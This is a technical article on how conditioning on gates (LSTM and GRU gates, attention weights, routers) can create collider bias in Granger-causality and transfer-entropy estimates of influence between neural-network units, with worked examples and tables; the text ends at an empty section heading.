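# Collider bias when lagged influence between network units is conditioned on a gate that depends on both

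## Lagged influence, gates and colliders

Collider bias is a statistical error caused by holding fixed a variable that two other variables both influence. The two can then look related although neither affects the other, or a real relation between them can disappear. Medical statisticians have known about the error since the 1940s. It can also distort attempts to work out, from recordings, which parts of a neural network influence which. Many networks contain gates, which are numbers that the network computes to scale how much of one signal reaches another. A gate often depends on both the sending side and the receiving side.

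Take two units of a network, where a unit is any part whose value one can record at each step, such as a single neuron. Call one the source, S, and the other the target, T. Plain S and T stand for the values at one step, and T⁺ stands for the target's value at the next. The source drives the target only while a gate G is open:

T⁺ = c·G·S + noise

Suppose a fair coin outside the network sets the gate G to 1 (open) or 0 (closed) at every step, and S averages zero. An analyst who fits one straight line to T⁺ against S over the whole record finds a slope of c/2, which is the average of the slope while the gate is open (c) and the slope while it is closed (0). Conditioning on the gate means splitting the record by the gate's value, which recovers both slopes. This does no harm here because the coin is unrelated to S and to anything else that affects T⁺. A trained network, however, usually computes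 the gate from its own activity, and the same split can then bias the estimated slopes.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

An activation time series is the list of values a unit takes over successive steps. In a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself, the steps are the network's updates. In a language model, they are usually tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. The two most common measures of influence between such series are both based on whether one unit's past helps predict another unit's future.

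The older measure is Granger causality, which comes from econometrics. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, define it with two regressions that both predict T⁺. The first uses only a conditioning set C, usually the target's own recorded past. The second uses C and the source's past as well. Granger causality is the log ratio of the two error variances:

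F = ln(error variance without the source ÷ error variance with it)

F is zero when the source's past adds nothing to the prediction, and it is never negative because adding a predictor cannot worsen a best fit. The conditional form adds the past of other variables to C. Both regressions then include those variables, so their errors differ only by what the source's past contributes.

In the coin example, c is 1, S and the noise each follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the target does not depend on its own past, so C is empty.

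| Steps in the analysis | Slope on S | Variance of T⁺ | Error variance with S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| Gate open | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Gate closed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

G by itself does not predict T⁺, so adding it to both regressions as one more column leaves the slope on S at 0.5 and F at 0.18. The regression must include the product G·S to let the slope on S differ between open and closed steps. When the source's terms include this product, adding them lowers the error variance from 1.5 to 1, and F rises to ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

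Transfer entropy replaces error variance with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty about a variable. It is the amount by which uncertainty about T⁺ shrinks when somebody who already knows C also learns S:

I(S;T⁺|C) = H(T⁺|C) − H(T⁺|C,S)

Transfer entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. As with Granger causality, the conditional form differs only in adding variables to C. The definition doesn't assume a linear relationship, so transfer entropy can detect influences that a linear regression misses.

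For normally distributed (Gaussian) variables, Granger causality (F) is twice the transfer entropy, as Barnett and colleagues prove. A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ ln(2πe·v). Transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies, one for each error variance, so the constants cancel and leave half the log of the variance ratio, which is F/2. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) states the same identity for groups of variables, with conditioning.

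A gate generally breaks the Gaussian assumption, even when everything around the gate satisfies it. Within the open steps of the coin example, the identity holds, with an F of 0.69 and a transfer entropy of 0.35 nats. Both are zero within the closed steps, so the transfer entropy conditional on the gate averages 0.17 nats. Half of the F from the regression with the product term is instead 0.20, because that regression pools open and closed steps, and T⁺ over the pooled steps is a mixture of two normal distributions.

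The gap can be much wider if the coin sets the gate to +1 or −1, so that the source pushes the target up half the time and down half the time. The overall slope and F are then exactly zero, but the transfer entropy is positive because a large S still predicts a large T⁺ of either sign. Barnett and colleagues note that nonzero Granger causality implies nonzero transfer entropy even without the Gaussian assumption, so the reverse cannot happen. They also warn that transfer entropy is harder to estimate from samples and that results vary by technique.

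### Causal graphs and open paths

*Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) works out transfer entropy for Gaussian processes on simple networks whose links are known. On directed trees, where influence spreads from a root into branches, using transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produces many false links, because nodes on different branches are influenced by the same ancestor. Conditioning on the right nodes removes these links. Whether it is safe to condition on more variables depends on where they sit among the causes.

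A causal graph makes the position visible. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a variable to whatever it influences directly. For time series, each unit gets a separate node at each step. A path is any route from one node to another along the arrows, whichever way the arrows point. What matters is how the arrows meet at the nodes in between:

- In a chain, S → M → T⁺, the source influences the target through M. Association passes along the path until the analyst holds M fixed.
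- In a fork, S ← M → T⁺, M is a common cause of both ends. Here too association passes until the analyst holds M fixed.
- In a collider, S → M ← U, two arrows point into M. No association passes, and holding M fixed lets it through.

A path is open when the analyst conditions on none of its chain or fork nodes and, for every collider on it, conditions on either the collider or something the collider influences. If no path between S and T⁺ is open, the two are independent given C, and the true transfer entropy is zero. It is easy to overlook that an analyst who only sorts steps into "gate high" and "gate low", without using the gate's exact value, has still conditioned on something the gate influences.

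Joseph Berkson described the classic case of collider bias in 1946, using hospital patients. Suppose diabetes and gallbladder inflammation each affect one person in ten, independently, and a hospital admits everyone who has either condition and nobody else. Among its patients, one diabetic in ten has an inflamed gallbladder, but every non-diabetic does, because a patient without diabetes must have been admitted for gallbladder inflammation.

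In the coin example, the graph has two arrows into T⁺, one from S and one from G, and none into G. The gate is a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of an influence. Causal graphs have no special mark for moderators, so the arrow from G looks like any other. Since G lies on no path between S and T⁺, conditioning on it opens no path between them. But if S and a second input U both affect the gate, and U also affects T⁺ by a separate route, then conditioning on G opens the path S → G ← U → T⁺, which is otherwise blocked.

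In *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, Adedayo (2025) interprets Granger causality as a test of independence on such a graph. A test on two variables alone gives false links in chains and forks. A test that also conditions on the other recorded variables removes these, but gives a false link wherever one of those variables is a collider. Adedayo therefore accepts a link only if both tests find it, assuming that the data include every common cause. In gated networks, this rule can reject a real influence. With the gate that flips between +1 and −1, S and T⁺ have no linear correlation, so a two-variable test that looks for correlation misses the link.

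### Prediction and wiring

An estimate of F = 0.3, for example, can support two different claims. One is that somebody who knows C will predict T⁺ better, by that amount, after learning S. Apart from sampling error, this is true by construction, even when C contains a collider. For instance, a non-diabetic patient on Berkson's wards is certain to have an inflamed gallbladder.

The other claim is about wiring, namely that the network contains a connection through which S acts on T⁺, so that setting S to a different value while leaving the rest of that step alone would change T⁺. Barnett and colleagues distinguish the two claims and hold that only perturbing a system and observing the result can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure. From here on, "bias" means an error about wiring, where an estimate leads its reader to infer a connection that doesn't exist, miss one that does,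 or get a connection's sign or strength wrong.

How far the readings can diverge, even with no gate and no collider in sight, is the subject of Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*. Their simplest system has a target that remembers its own past and a source that drives it:

T⁺ = a·T + c·S + noise

As a measure of response they take c² times the variance of S, divided by the variance of the noise. This is the size of the target's reaction to a typical movement of the source, relative to the noise. As the Granger measure they take the relative rise in error variance when the regression loses S, which equals e^F − 1. The two are tied by an exact formula:

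Granger measure = response × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between S and T at the earlier step. The shortfall occurs because T already carries part of the source's variation. When S is dropped from the regression, T's coefficient absorbs that part, and only the remainder counts as the source's contribution. With a response of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the Granger measure is 0.36 and F is 0.31, whereas an uncorrelated source with the same coefficient c would give F = 0.69.

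In resting-state brain scans of ten people, with 80 regions each, Cattafesta and colleagues found that the Granger measure was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned on the receiving region alone, and 73.0% below when they also conditioned on all the other regions. Nobody stimulated the brains, so the response was computed from a fitted linear model. The percentages compare two summaries of that model and do not show how well either matches the real wiring.

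Cattafesta and colleagues also prove that, in a linear system, further conditioning can only lower the Granger measure relative to the response. The proof requires a fixed coefficient from source to target, but a gate makes that coefficient vary, so the proof does not rule out an overestimate when we condition on a gate. In the coin example, conditioning on the gate legitimately raised F from 0.18 to 0.41, but the linear result does not guarantee that other increases will be legitimate.

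Neuroscientists have terms for the two readings but use them inconsistently. *The connected brain* (2016) classes transfer entropy as a measure of functional connectivity, meaning statistical dependence, and reserves "effective connectivity" for directed influence in a model that explains the dependence. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) uses "effective connectivity" for networks that it infers from activity with generalised transfer entropy, a variant of the measure. The activity comes from simulated neuronal cultures, where the true wiring is known. The number of inferred links depends on the threshold, and the relation between inferred and true density depends strongly on average axon length, so a threshold that gives the right density in one culture may not do so in another.

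### Estimates on the units of artificial networks

Lagged influence, gates and colliders should be easy to study in artificial networks, since an experimenter can record every unit, read every weight and repeat a run with one value changed. Few studies have estimated lagged influence between units in these networks, and those that have disagree on what counts as time.

Some studies measure lagged influence over the course of training. Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), in *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, measured transfer entropy between the layers of a feedforward network as it learned. Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking*, measured it between pairs of the three components that score the three classes in a tensor-network classifier, a model that borrows its structure from quantum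 physics, across training sweeps. These estimates concern whether a change in one part of a model precedes a change in another during learning. They do not show whether a signal passes between the parts when the trained model runs.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated depth as time instead. They followed 4,096 units of the language model Llama 3.1 8B through 64 successive recording points in its layers and computed the mutual information between each unit's value at one point and its value at the next. This measures how strongly a unit's value persists, but not influence between different units.

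In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring token-by-token influence. Their units are mostly attention heads, the components of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head assigns every earlier token an attention weight, which scales how much of that token's signal gets through. The model wrote 100 tokens for each prompt, and they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they then split the information that the two carried about their joint next state. Redundant information is available from either head, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Synergy dominated in the middle layers of several model families, and redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. This pattern was absent at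 the start of training.

This lagged analysis of units in working language models is neither Granger causality nor transfer entropy. It does not condition on attention weights, which enter the recorded series itself because a head's output is a sum weighted by them. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the analysis is also pairwise (Rosas is an author of both papers). A pairwise analysis does not condition on a third head that drives both members of a pair, so the fork that head forms stays open.

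Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues intervened on their models. Switching off the most synergistic heads changed the output more than switching off random heads, and adding noise to the top quarter of them reduced performance on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to redundant or random heads. These experiments are good evidence that the heads affect what the model does, but they don't test whether any particular head acts on another.

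Directly comparing estimates with known wiring requires simulated circuits. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) recovers the weights of small synthetic networks from recordings that cover 66% of the units, with Granger causality as a refining step. For 30 units and 1,000 time steps, its error was 91% below chance. Every recorded unit received independent random stimulation, described in the paper as the most favourable case, and the connection weights did not change over time. Neither condition holds in a network whose gates respond to its own activity.

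Other recent work uses the same vocabulary for different purposes. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) trains a network to forecast several time series and then examines the network's internals for Granger causality among those series. *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses the attention map as the estimate, so attention is the result of the analysis rather than something the analyst holds fixed. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) applies transfer entropy, in a theoretical analysis, to the token sequences that language models process. *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (2021) does work with individual neurons, but it shows how easily the predictive and causal readings of transfer entropy are confused, since it describes transfer entropy as a measure of predictive information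 and not of causal flow, and then uses it to quantify causal relationships between neurons.

A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no study that estimates Granger causality or transfer entropy between a network's own units while conditioning on its attention weights. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search did not cover papers published only in journals or conference proceedings, and such a study might well use other terms. An analyst could easily introduce collider bias by conditioning on attention weights, but so far no published result is known to be affected.

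## Which gates depend on both the source and the target

Conditioning on a gate links the gate's causes to each other, so its effect on an estimate depends on the gate's inputs, which are given in each architecture's formulas. The network computes a gate score, which can be any number, and converts it into a gate. For a single score, it usually uses the sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), which returns a value between 0 and 1. Any gate input other than the source is a co-parent, U. The first co-parents to look for are on the target side, because they are likely to affect T⁺ by another route as well. They include the target's own earlier value and, in a language model, the state of the token at which the network computes T⁺.

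### Gates in recurrent networks

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced the LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates open and close access to a memory cell. In the form now in common use, every LSTM gate has the same formula:

gate = σ(w·x + v·h + b)

Here x is the current input, h is the vector of all hidden units' values at the earlier step, and w, v and b are learned. S and T are both entries of h, so every gate can depend on both of them and on every other hidden unit. The input gate of the target's cell scales what the cell takes in, including the source's signal. A forget gate, which the 1997 design lacked, sets how much of the cell's old content is kept. An output gate sets how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives.

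The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, comes from *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) and has no separate cell. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) gives its state update, which in the notation used here is:

T⁺ = z·T + (1 − z)·candidate

The update gate z has the same formula as the LSTM gates. The source's signal is part of the candidate, so it gets through when z is low. Some later papers swap z and 1 − z, so an analyst who sorts steps into "gate high" and "gate low" has to check which convention the code follows. The reset gate r scales the hidden values that enter the candidate, and it also depends on x and all of h. Versions of the GRU differ on whether r belongs to the sending unit or the receiving one. Either way, a signal from S passes through two gates before it reaches T⁺,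 and both can depend on S and T.

The network computes these gates after S and T and before T⁺, so the gate that scales the source's signal into T⁺ comes from the same update as T⁺. The next update's gate takes T⁺ as an input. If the recording is misaligned by one row and the analyst uses that gate instead, the analysis conditions on an effect of T⁺, the value the estimate is supposed to predict.

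Some recurrent networks leave h out of the gate, which lets the hardware process a whole sequence in parallel. The minGRU, a simplified GRU, computes z = σ(w·x + b), and its candidate also depends only on x. Selective state-space models such as Mamba compute a step size Δ from the input and, in the simplest case, multiply the old state by e^−Δ. With Δ = ln(1 + e^a) and a = w·x + b, that factor is 1/(1 + e^a), or 1 − σ(a), so σ(a) plays the same role as z in the minGRU.

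A gate of this kind does not take the target's earlier value as an input, and it can depend on the source only through x. In a stack of layers it often does, because x is the output of the layer below. If S is a unit in that lower layer, its earlier value affects its present value, which is an input to the gate. Within a single minGRU layer, the units' states do not affect one another, so there is no influence between them for a gate to scale.

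### Gates in transformers

A transformer keeps one state vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. In the original design, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token from the previous layer's output. Call the token that gathers information the reading token, q, and the token that holds the source k. The score is the dot product of the query at q and the key at k, divided by the square root of the key's length. Since the query is one matrix times the state x_q and the key is another matrix times the state x_k, the two matrices and the scaling merge into a single matrix W:

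score(q,k) = x_q·W·x_k

The function is bilinear, which means that doubling either state doubles the score. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

weight(q,k) = e^score(q,k) ÷ sum of e^score(q,j) over all tokens j that q can read

In a model that writes text, a mask lets token q read only from itself and earlier tokens. The attention head's output at q is the weighted sum of those tokens' values. The weight on a source token j depends on j through its key, on q through its query, and on every other token q can read through the softmax.

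Competition between tokens can change a gate even when the source and the target side stay the same. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.88. If the second token's score rises to 2, the first token's weight falls to 0.5. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also tries sigmoid attention weights, which do not compete, so a score of 2 gives 0.88 whatever the other tokens contain.

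The remaining gates in a transformer each depend on the state of a single token. Vaswani and colleagues apply each layer's feed-forward network to every position separately, using the formula max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. The max is a gate, since it multiplies positive hidden values by 1 and negative ones by 0. Many newer models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden value is a product g(w·x)·(v·x) and the smooth function g replaces the on-off switch. Mixture-of-experts models add a router, which gives each expert (a separate feed-forward network) a score w·x and sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores. Some models also multiply the output of each attention head by σ(w·x_q).

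The gate in a gated MLP or a router can depend on both the source S and the target T when the time steps are layers, as in Fernando and Guitchounts, because S and T are then entries of the same x. When the steps are tokens, S belongs to an earlier token and is not in x. The gate may still be correlated with S, because attention in lower layers has already copied information from the earlier token into x.

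In the table, "target side" means the target's own earlier value or the state of the token at which the network computes T⁺.

| Gate | Score | Depends on source? | Depends on target side? | Depends on third parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, GRU | w·x + v·h + b | Yes | Yes | Yes, other hidden units and the current input |
| minGRU, selective state-space model | w·x + b | Only through the current input | Not on the target's earlier value | Yes, the rest of the current input |
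| Softmax attention | x_q·W·x_k, compared with other tokens' scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, all other tokens that q can read |
| Sigmoid attention | x_q·W·x_k | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gated MLP | w·x | Only if the steps are layers | Yes | No |
| Expert router | w·x, compared with other experts' scores | Only if the steps are layers | Yes | Only if other tokens compete for places at an expert |
| Output gate after attention | w·x_q | No, if S is at an earlier token | Yes | No |

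### The attention score, feature by feature

The attention score differs from an LSTM or GRU score in how the two sides combine. In a recurrent network the score is a sum, and one extra unit of S adds the same amount to it whatever T is. In attention the two sides multiply. Suppose each state is a sum of features, which are directions in the state space that stand for properties such as "is a noun". Write x_q as a sum of features fᵢ with strengths αᵢ, and x_k as a sum of features gⱼ with strengths βⱼ. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair:

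score(q,k) = sum over i and j of αᵢ·βⱼ·(fᵢ·W·gⱼ)

The factor in brackets is a fixed property of the head. Say it is 1.5 for the pair "verb without a subject" at the reading token and "noun" at the source token. If the verb feature has strength 2 and the noun feature strength 1, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the verb feature is absent, the pair adds nothing, however strong the noun feature is.

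Some models add a constant vector (a bias) to the query, which adds a term to the score that depends on the source token alone. A bias on the key adds a term that depends on the reading token alone, which cancels because it shifts all the competing scores equally. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can move both biases and rotations into the token states and keep a single matrix W for each head.

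Nobody can look up a real model's features, but the singular value decomposition of W supplies candidates. It writes W as a sum of terms, each with a strength mᵢ, a query direction uᵢ and a key direction vᵢ:

score(q,k) = sum over i of mᵢ·(x_q·uᵢ)·(vᵢ·x_k)

Each term pairs one number from the source token with one co-parent, x_q·uᵢ. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) takes these directions from the heads' weights, without any training, and uses them to trace a circuit in the small language model GPT-2.

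Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked whether the directions match the features a head uses. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, whose head had to attend whenever one chosen feature was present at the reading token and another at the source token. After training, W had a single large term, and its two directions lined up with the two features. The match also held with 100 features and 20 such pairs. They prove that the match is exact for one pair if the features are uncorrelated and spread evenly over all directions, and that correlated features tilt the directions. In GPT-2 and Pythia they could test only a consequence of alignment, that a few terms should account for most of a score, and it held.

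### Query-side inputs in real models

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from a feature the researcher chooses, whereas Anthropic's query-key attributions use features found by a separately trained network. They collect keys that match a query on the chosen feature and keys that do not, average the products of query and key within each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the part of the interaction due to that feature, and its rank is the number of dimensions the feature occupies.

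The first heads studied in Llama 3.1 8B pick out the members of a category, such as fruits, from a list. Each of five categories took up one dimension. The model was then given statements about which object was in which box and asked where one of the objects was. The heads that found the right box used the object's place in the order, which took two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took nine or ten.

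To check these subspaces, Lee and colleagues swapped the relevant part of the key between two tokens and left the query unchanged. Swapping the category part moved much of the attention from one token to the other, and so did swapping order and identity together. Random subspaces of the same size had far less effect. But some attention did not move, and order and identity did not explain all of the score. An analyst who adds the known query features to C would therefore still omit some co-parents. The researchers also found these low ranks in heads they had selected for doing these tasks.

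Attention can also depend on a match between specific parts of the query and key weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into such parts. One query-side part responds to certain copula verbs, such as "is", and affects attention only when one of two matching key-side parts is active at an earlier token. With one of these two, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Parts like these typically span several heads, so the attention weights of different heads can share a co-parent.

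Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, trace the inputs to an attention score back to the components that produced them. When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended if those components had written nothing in that subspace. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so they use the source token's score minus the average of the others. The subspaces they found were small, and removing the signals in them affected the models' performance while barely changing the direction of the token states.

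Franco and colleagues (2026) replaced this difference of scores with the actual softmax weight and got smaller traces. On sentences that test whether a model can name the recipient of an object, the average trace fell from 205 components to 85 in GPT-2 Small and from 688 to 87 in Gemma-2 2B. They conclude that many of the earlier components were spurious. Even a correct trace, however, is incomplete for studying collider bias, because the procedure removes signals one at a time, the most influential first, and stops once the attention weight drops below a threshold. An input the procedure never removed can still change the weight, which makes it a co-parent.

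One of their GPT-2 traces shows where a co-parent can come from. The prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the correct next word is "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. Head 6 of layer 8 writes the same feature into the final "to", and head 9 of layer 9 then attends from there to "Kelly" because the features match. A language model wrote the description "second item of a pair", which may be wrong, but locating the writes doesn't depend on it.

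### The target's recorded past and the gate's inputs

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a unit S in the output of layer 8 at "Kelly" influences a unit T in the output of that layer 9 head at the final "to". The conditioning set C would normally contain the target's recorded past, which is T's values at "basketball" and earlier words. The attention weight depends on the whole output of layer 8 at "to", including what head 6 has just added there.

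The target's past is not an input to this gate. When a transformer processes a fixed text, signals pass only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. The value of T at "basketball" is an output of layer 9, so it cannot affect the output of layer 8 at "to". The past values of other units in layer 9 cannot affect it either, so recording more of them doesn't help. For the same reason, two units in the same layer cannot affect each other across tokens, and any lagged dependence between them in a fixed text must come from shared causes.

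Conditioning on the target's past can still remove some of the variation in a co-parent if the two are correlated. For Gaussian variables with correlation r, holding the past fixed leaves 1 − r² of the co-parent's variance, which is 75% at r = 0.5 and still 19% at r = 0.9. One recorded unit is also a single number, whereas the state at the reading token in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. Lee and colleagues found that an object's identity alone takes up nine or ten dimensions there.

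A GRU has a milder version of the problem. The target's earlier value is an input to the gate, so C covers that co-parent exactly. In a layer of 500 units, however, C omits the 498 units other than S and T. Adding their past values to C would still leave out the current input x, which arrives only at the step that produces T⁺.

When a transformer writes its own text, the target's past can affect the gate in one way. The value of T at one token can change which token the model writes next, and the state at that new token feeds the attention score. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues made their recordings while the model was writing its own text. Because this effect occurs only through the choice of token, two values of T that lead to the same token affect the gate equally.

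## When conditioning on the gate creates false influence

Conditioning on a GRU gate or an attention weight is risky because both have inputs that the usual conditioning set leaves out. If a gate has no such inputs, conditioning on it can hide an influence but cannot create one.

### Gates that depend only on the source and the conditioning set

Suppose G is an exact function of S and C. A GRU with two units and no outside input has gates like this, because each score is a weighted sum of S and T, and C contains T. The proof that such a gate is safe uses the chain rule for information. The information that two variables jointly carry about T⁺ is what one of them carries plus what the other adds. Taking S and G in either order gives:

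I(S,G;T⁺|C) = I(S;T⁺|C) + I(G;T⁺|C,S)

I(S,G;T⁺|C) = I(G;T⁺|C) + I(S;T⁺|C,G)

Anyone who knows S and C can work out G, so I(G;T⁺|C,S) is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal leaves:

I(S;T⁺|C,G) = I(S;T⁺|C) − I(G;T⁺|C)

The subtracted term is never negative, so conditioning on G cannot raise the transfer entropy. If S carries no information about T⁺ given C, it also carries none given both C and G.

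Conditioning on the gate can remove all of the measured influence. Let S and T be independent fair bits, let the network compute G = S AND T, and let T⁺ equal G. Half the time T is 1, so T⁺ equals S and S provides 1 bit of information about it. When T is 0, T⁺ is 0 whatever S is. The transfer entropy given T is therefore 0.5 bit. If the analyst also conditions on G, the estimate drops to 0 because G determines T⁺, even though flipping S while T is 1 would flip T⁺.

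More often the loss is partial. If T⁺ = S + noise, where S and the noise each have variance 1, and the gate is open whenever S is positive, then F is 0.69 over all steps and 0.31 within the open steps. The slope on S is 1 in both cases, but F is lower within the open steps because S varies less when it is restricted to positive values.

The chain rule's guarantee applies to transfer entropy, but a linear Granger regression can break it when T⁺ depends nonlinearly on C. Let S and T be independent standard normals, let T⁺ = T² + noise of variance 1, and let the gate score be S + T². A regression of T⁺ on T alone has an error variance of 3, because T² has variance 2 and no linear correlation with T. Adding S changes nothing, so F is 0. If both regressions also include the gate score, S gets a slope of −1 and F rises to ln(5/3), or 0.51, because the score minus S is exactly T², the term missing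 from the original regression. The transfer entropy is still zero, and F returns to zero if T² is added to both regressions.

### Three requirements for false influence

Suppose S has no influence on T⁺. For an estimate that conditions on the gate to show one anyway, three things must all be true, given C:

- The gate varies with S.
- The gate also varies with some co-parent U that is not in C.
- U predicts T⁺, given C and S, by a route other than the gate.

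Together they form the path S → G ← U → T⁺. With G fixed, a high S means U was probably low (if both raise the gate), which changes the prediction of T⁺.

If any of the three is missing, the path is broken. If an external coin flip sets the gate, the gate does not depend on S. If the gate has no co-parents outside C, this is the safe case above. If a co-parent U feeds only the gate, it can reach T⁺ only through G. Conditioning on G blocks that route, so S's information about U does not help predict T⁺.

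In a large GRU layer, almost any pair of units meets all three requirements when C contains only the target's past, because the other hidden units feed both the target's gate and its candidate. The exceptions are units whose weights into the gate or the candidate are close to zero.

Conditioning can add apparent influence to an estimate as well as remove it, so influence that is visible after conditioning may not be real. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) give a small example in *Information Flows?*. If S and U are fair bits and T⁺ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (an exclusive or), the transfer entropy from S to T⁺ is 0, but it is 1 bit when the analyst conditions on U. Conditioning on U removes redundant information about T⁺ and adds synergistic information.

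In that example the increase reflects real wiring, since flipping S always flips T⁺. With a collider gate the estimate also rises from zero, but flipping S does not change T⁺. The size of the increase does not distinguish the two cases. *Disentangling high order effects in the transfer entropy* (2024) counts any increase from added conditioning variables as synergistic information flow, so it would also count the false influence from a collider gate if the gate were among those variables. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) takes the minimum over all possible conditioning sets. This correctly gives zero for the collider gate, because the estimate is already zero with the empty set, but it also gives zero for the exclusive or, where the influence is real.

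### A gate that adds the source to a co-parent

The simplest example with all three requirements has a score that is the sum of two inputs. Let S and U be independent standard normals, let the gate score be S + U, and let

T⁺ = βU + noise

where the noise has variance 1. S has no influence on T⁺, and C is empty. Without the gate, a regression of T⁺ on S has a slope of 0.

Suppose the analyst adds the exact score to both regressions. Since U is the score minus S, the equation for T⁺ becomes:

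T⁺ = β·score − β·S + noise

The slope on S is now −β. If U excites the target, S appears to inhibit it just as strongly. With β = 1, the score alone leaves half of U's variance unexplained, so the error variance is 1.5. Adding S determines U exactly and reduces the error variance to 1. F is therefore ln 1.5 = 0.405, and the transfer entropy is half that, about 0.20 nats.

Analysts are more likely to keep only the steps at which the gate is open. Suppose the gate opens when S + U is above 0. When S is −2, the gate opens only if U is above 2, and U averages 2.37 over the open steps. When S is 0, U must be above 0, and its average is 0.80. When S is 2, U only needs to be above −2, and its average is 0.06. Among the open steps, the average of U therefore falls as S rises.

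The slope of the best straight line follows from a formula in Elwert and Segarra (2020), in *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection*, which concerns a different estimation method but uses the same kind of selection. When one keeps only the cases where a normally distributed score is above a threshold, the covariance of any two jointly normal variables X and Y drops by

ψ · cov(X,score) · cov(Y,score) ÷ var(score)

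The factor ψ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the share of cases kept. It is 2/π when that share is half. Here S and U each have a covariance of 1 with the score, and the score has a variance of 2, so:

- the variance of S falls from 1 to 1 − 1/π = 0.682
- the covariance of S and U falls from 0 to −1/π = −0.318
- the slope of U on S is −0.318 ÷ 0.682 = −1/(π − 1) = −0.467

The slope of T⁺ on S is therefore −0.467β. With β = 1, the error variance is 1.682 without S and 1.533 with it, and F is about 0.093. The closed steps give the same slope by symmetry, so comparing open with closed steps does not reveal the false influence.

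An F of 0.093 is small but easy to detect. The usual large-sample test is significant at the 5% level when F times the number of steps exceeds 3.84. This false influence reaches that threshold at around 42 open steps, and longer recordings make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Holding U fixed as well removes the bias in the thresholded case. Whether a step is kept depends only on S and U, so selection does not affect the noise in T⁺, and regressing T⁺ on S and U gives S a slope of 0. Holding U fixed does not help when conditioning on the exact score, because the score and U together determine S. S then has no variation left, so F is 0 whether or not S influences T⁺.

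*Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same structure in climate science. Soil moisture switches a causal link on and off, and it depends on both precipitation and the heat carried away by evaporation. Analysing only the dry periods creates a spurious correlation between precipitation and that heat flow. One of the paper's formal examples is a threshold on the sum of two variables and noise, which is the gate above with an extra random input.

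### Real influences that shrink, vanish or change sign

Now let the source have a real influence α:

T⁺ = αS + βU + noise

The false slope adds to the real one, so the analyst finds a slope of α − β when conditioning on the exact score and α − 0.467β when keeping only the open steps. If α and β are both positive, the apparent influence in the open steps turns negative once β exceeds (π − 1)α, or about 2.14α. The table shows the slope on S for α = 0.5.

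| β | No gate in the analysis | Open steps only | Exact score held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

With β = 1, the source's apparent influence in the open steps nearly disappears, and an analyst would probably conclude there is no connection. With β = −1, it almost doubles.

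In these examples, the gate is a number that the network computes from S and U. It doesn't scale anything, so the influence of S on T⁺ is the same whether the gate is open or closed. When the gate also transmits the influence it is supposed to scale, the false slope mixes with a real change in slope, and separating them requires further evidence.

### Gates with many inputs

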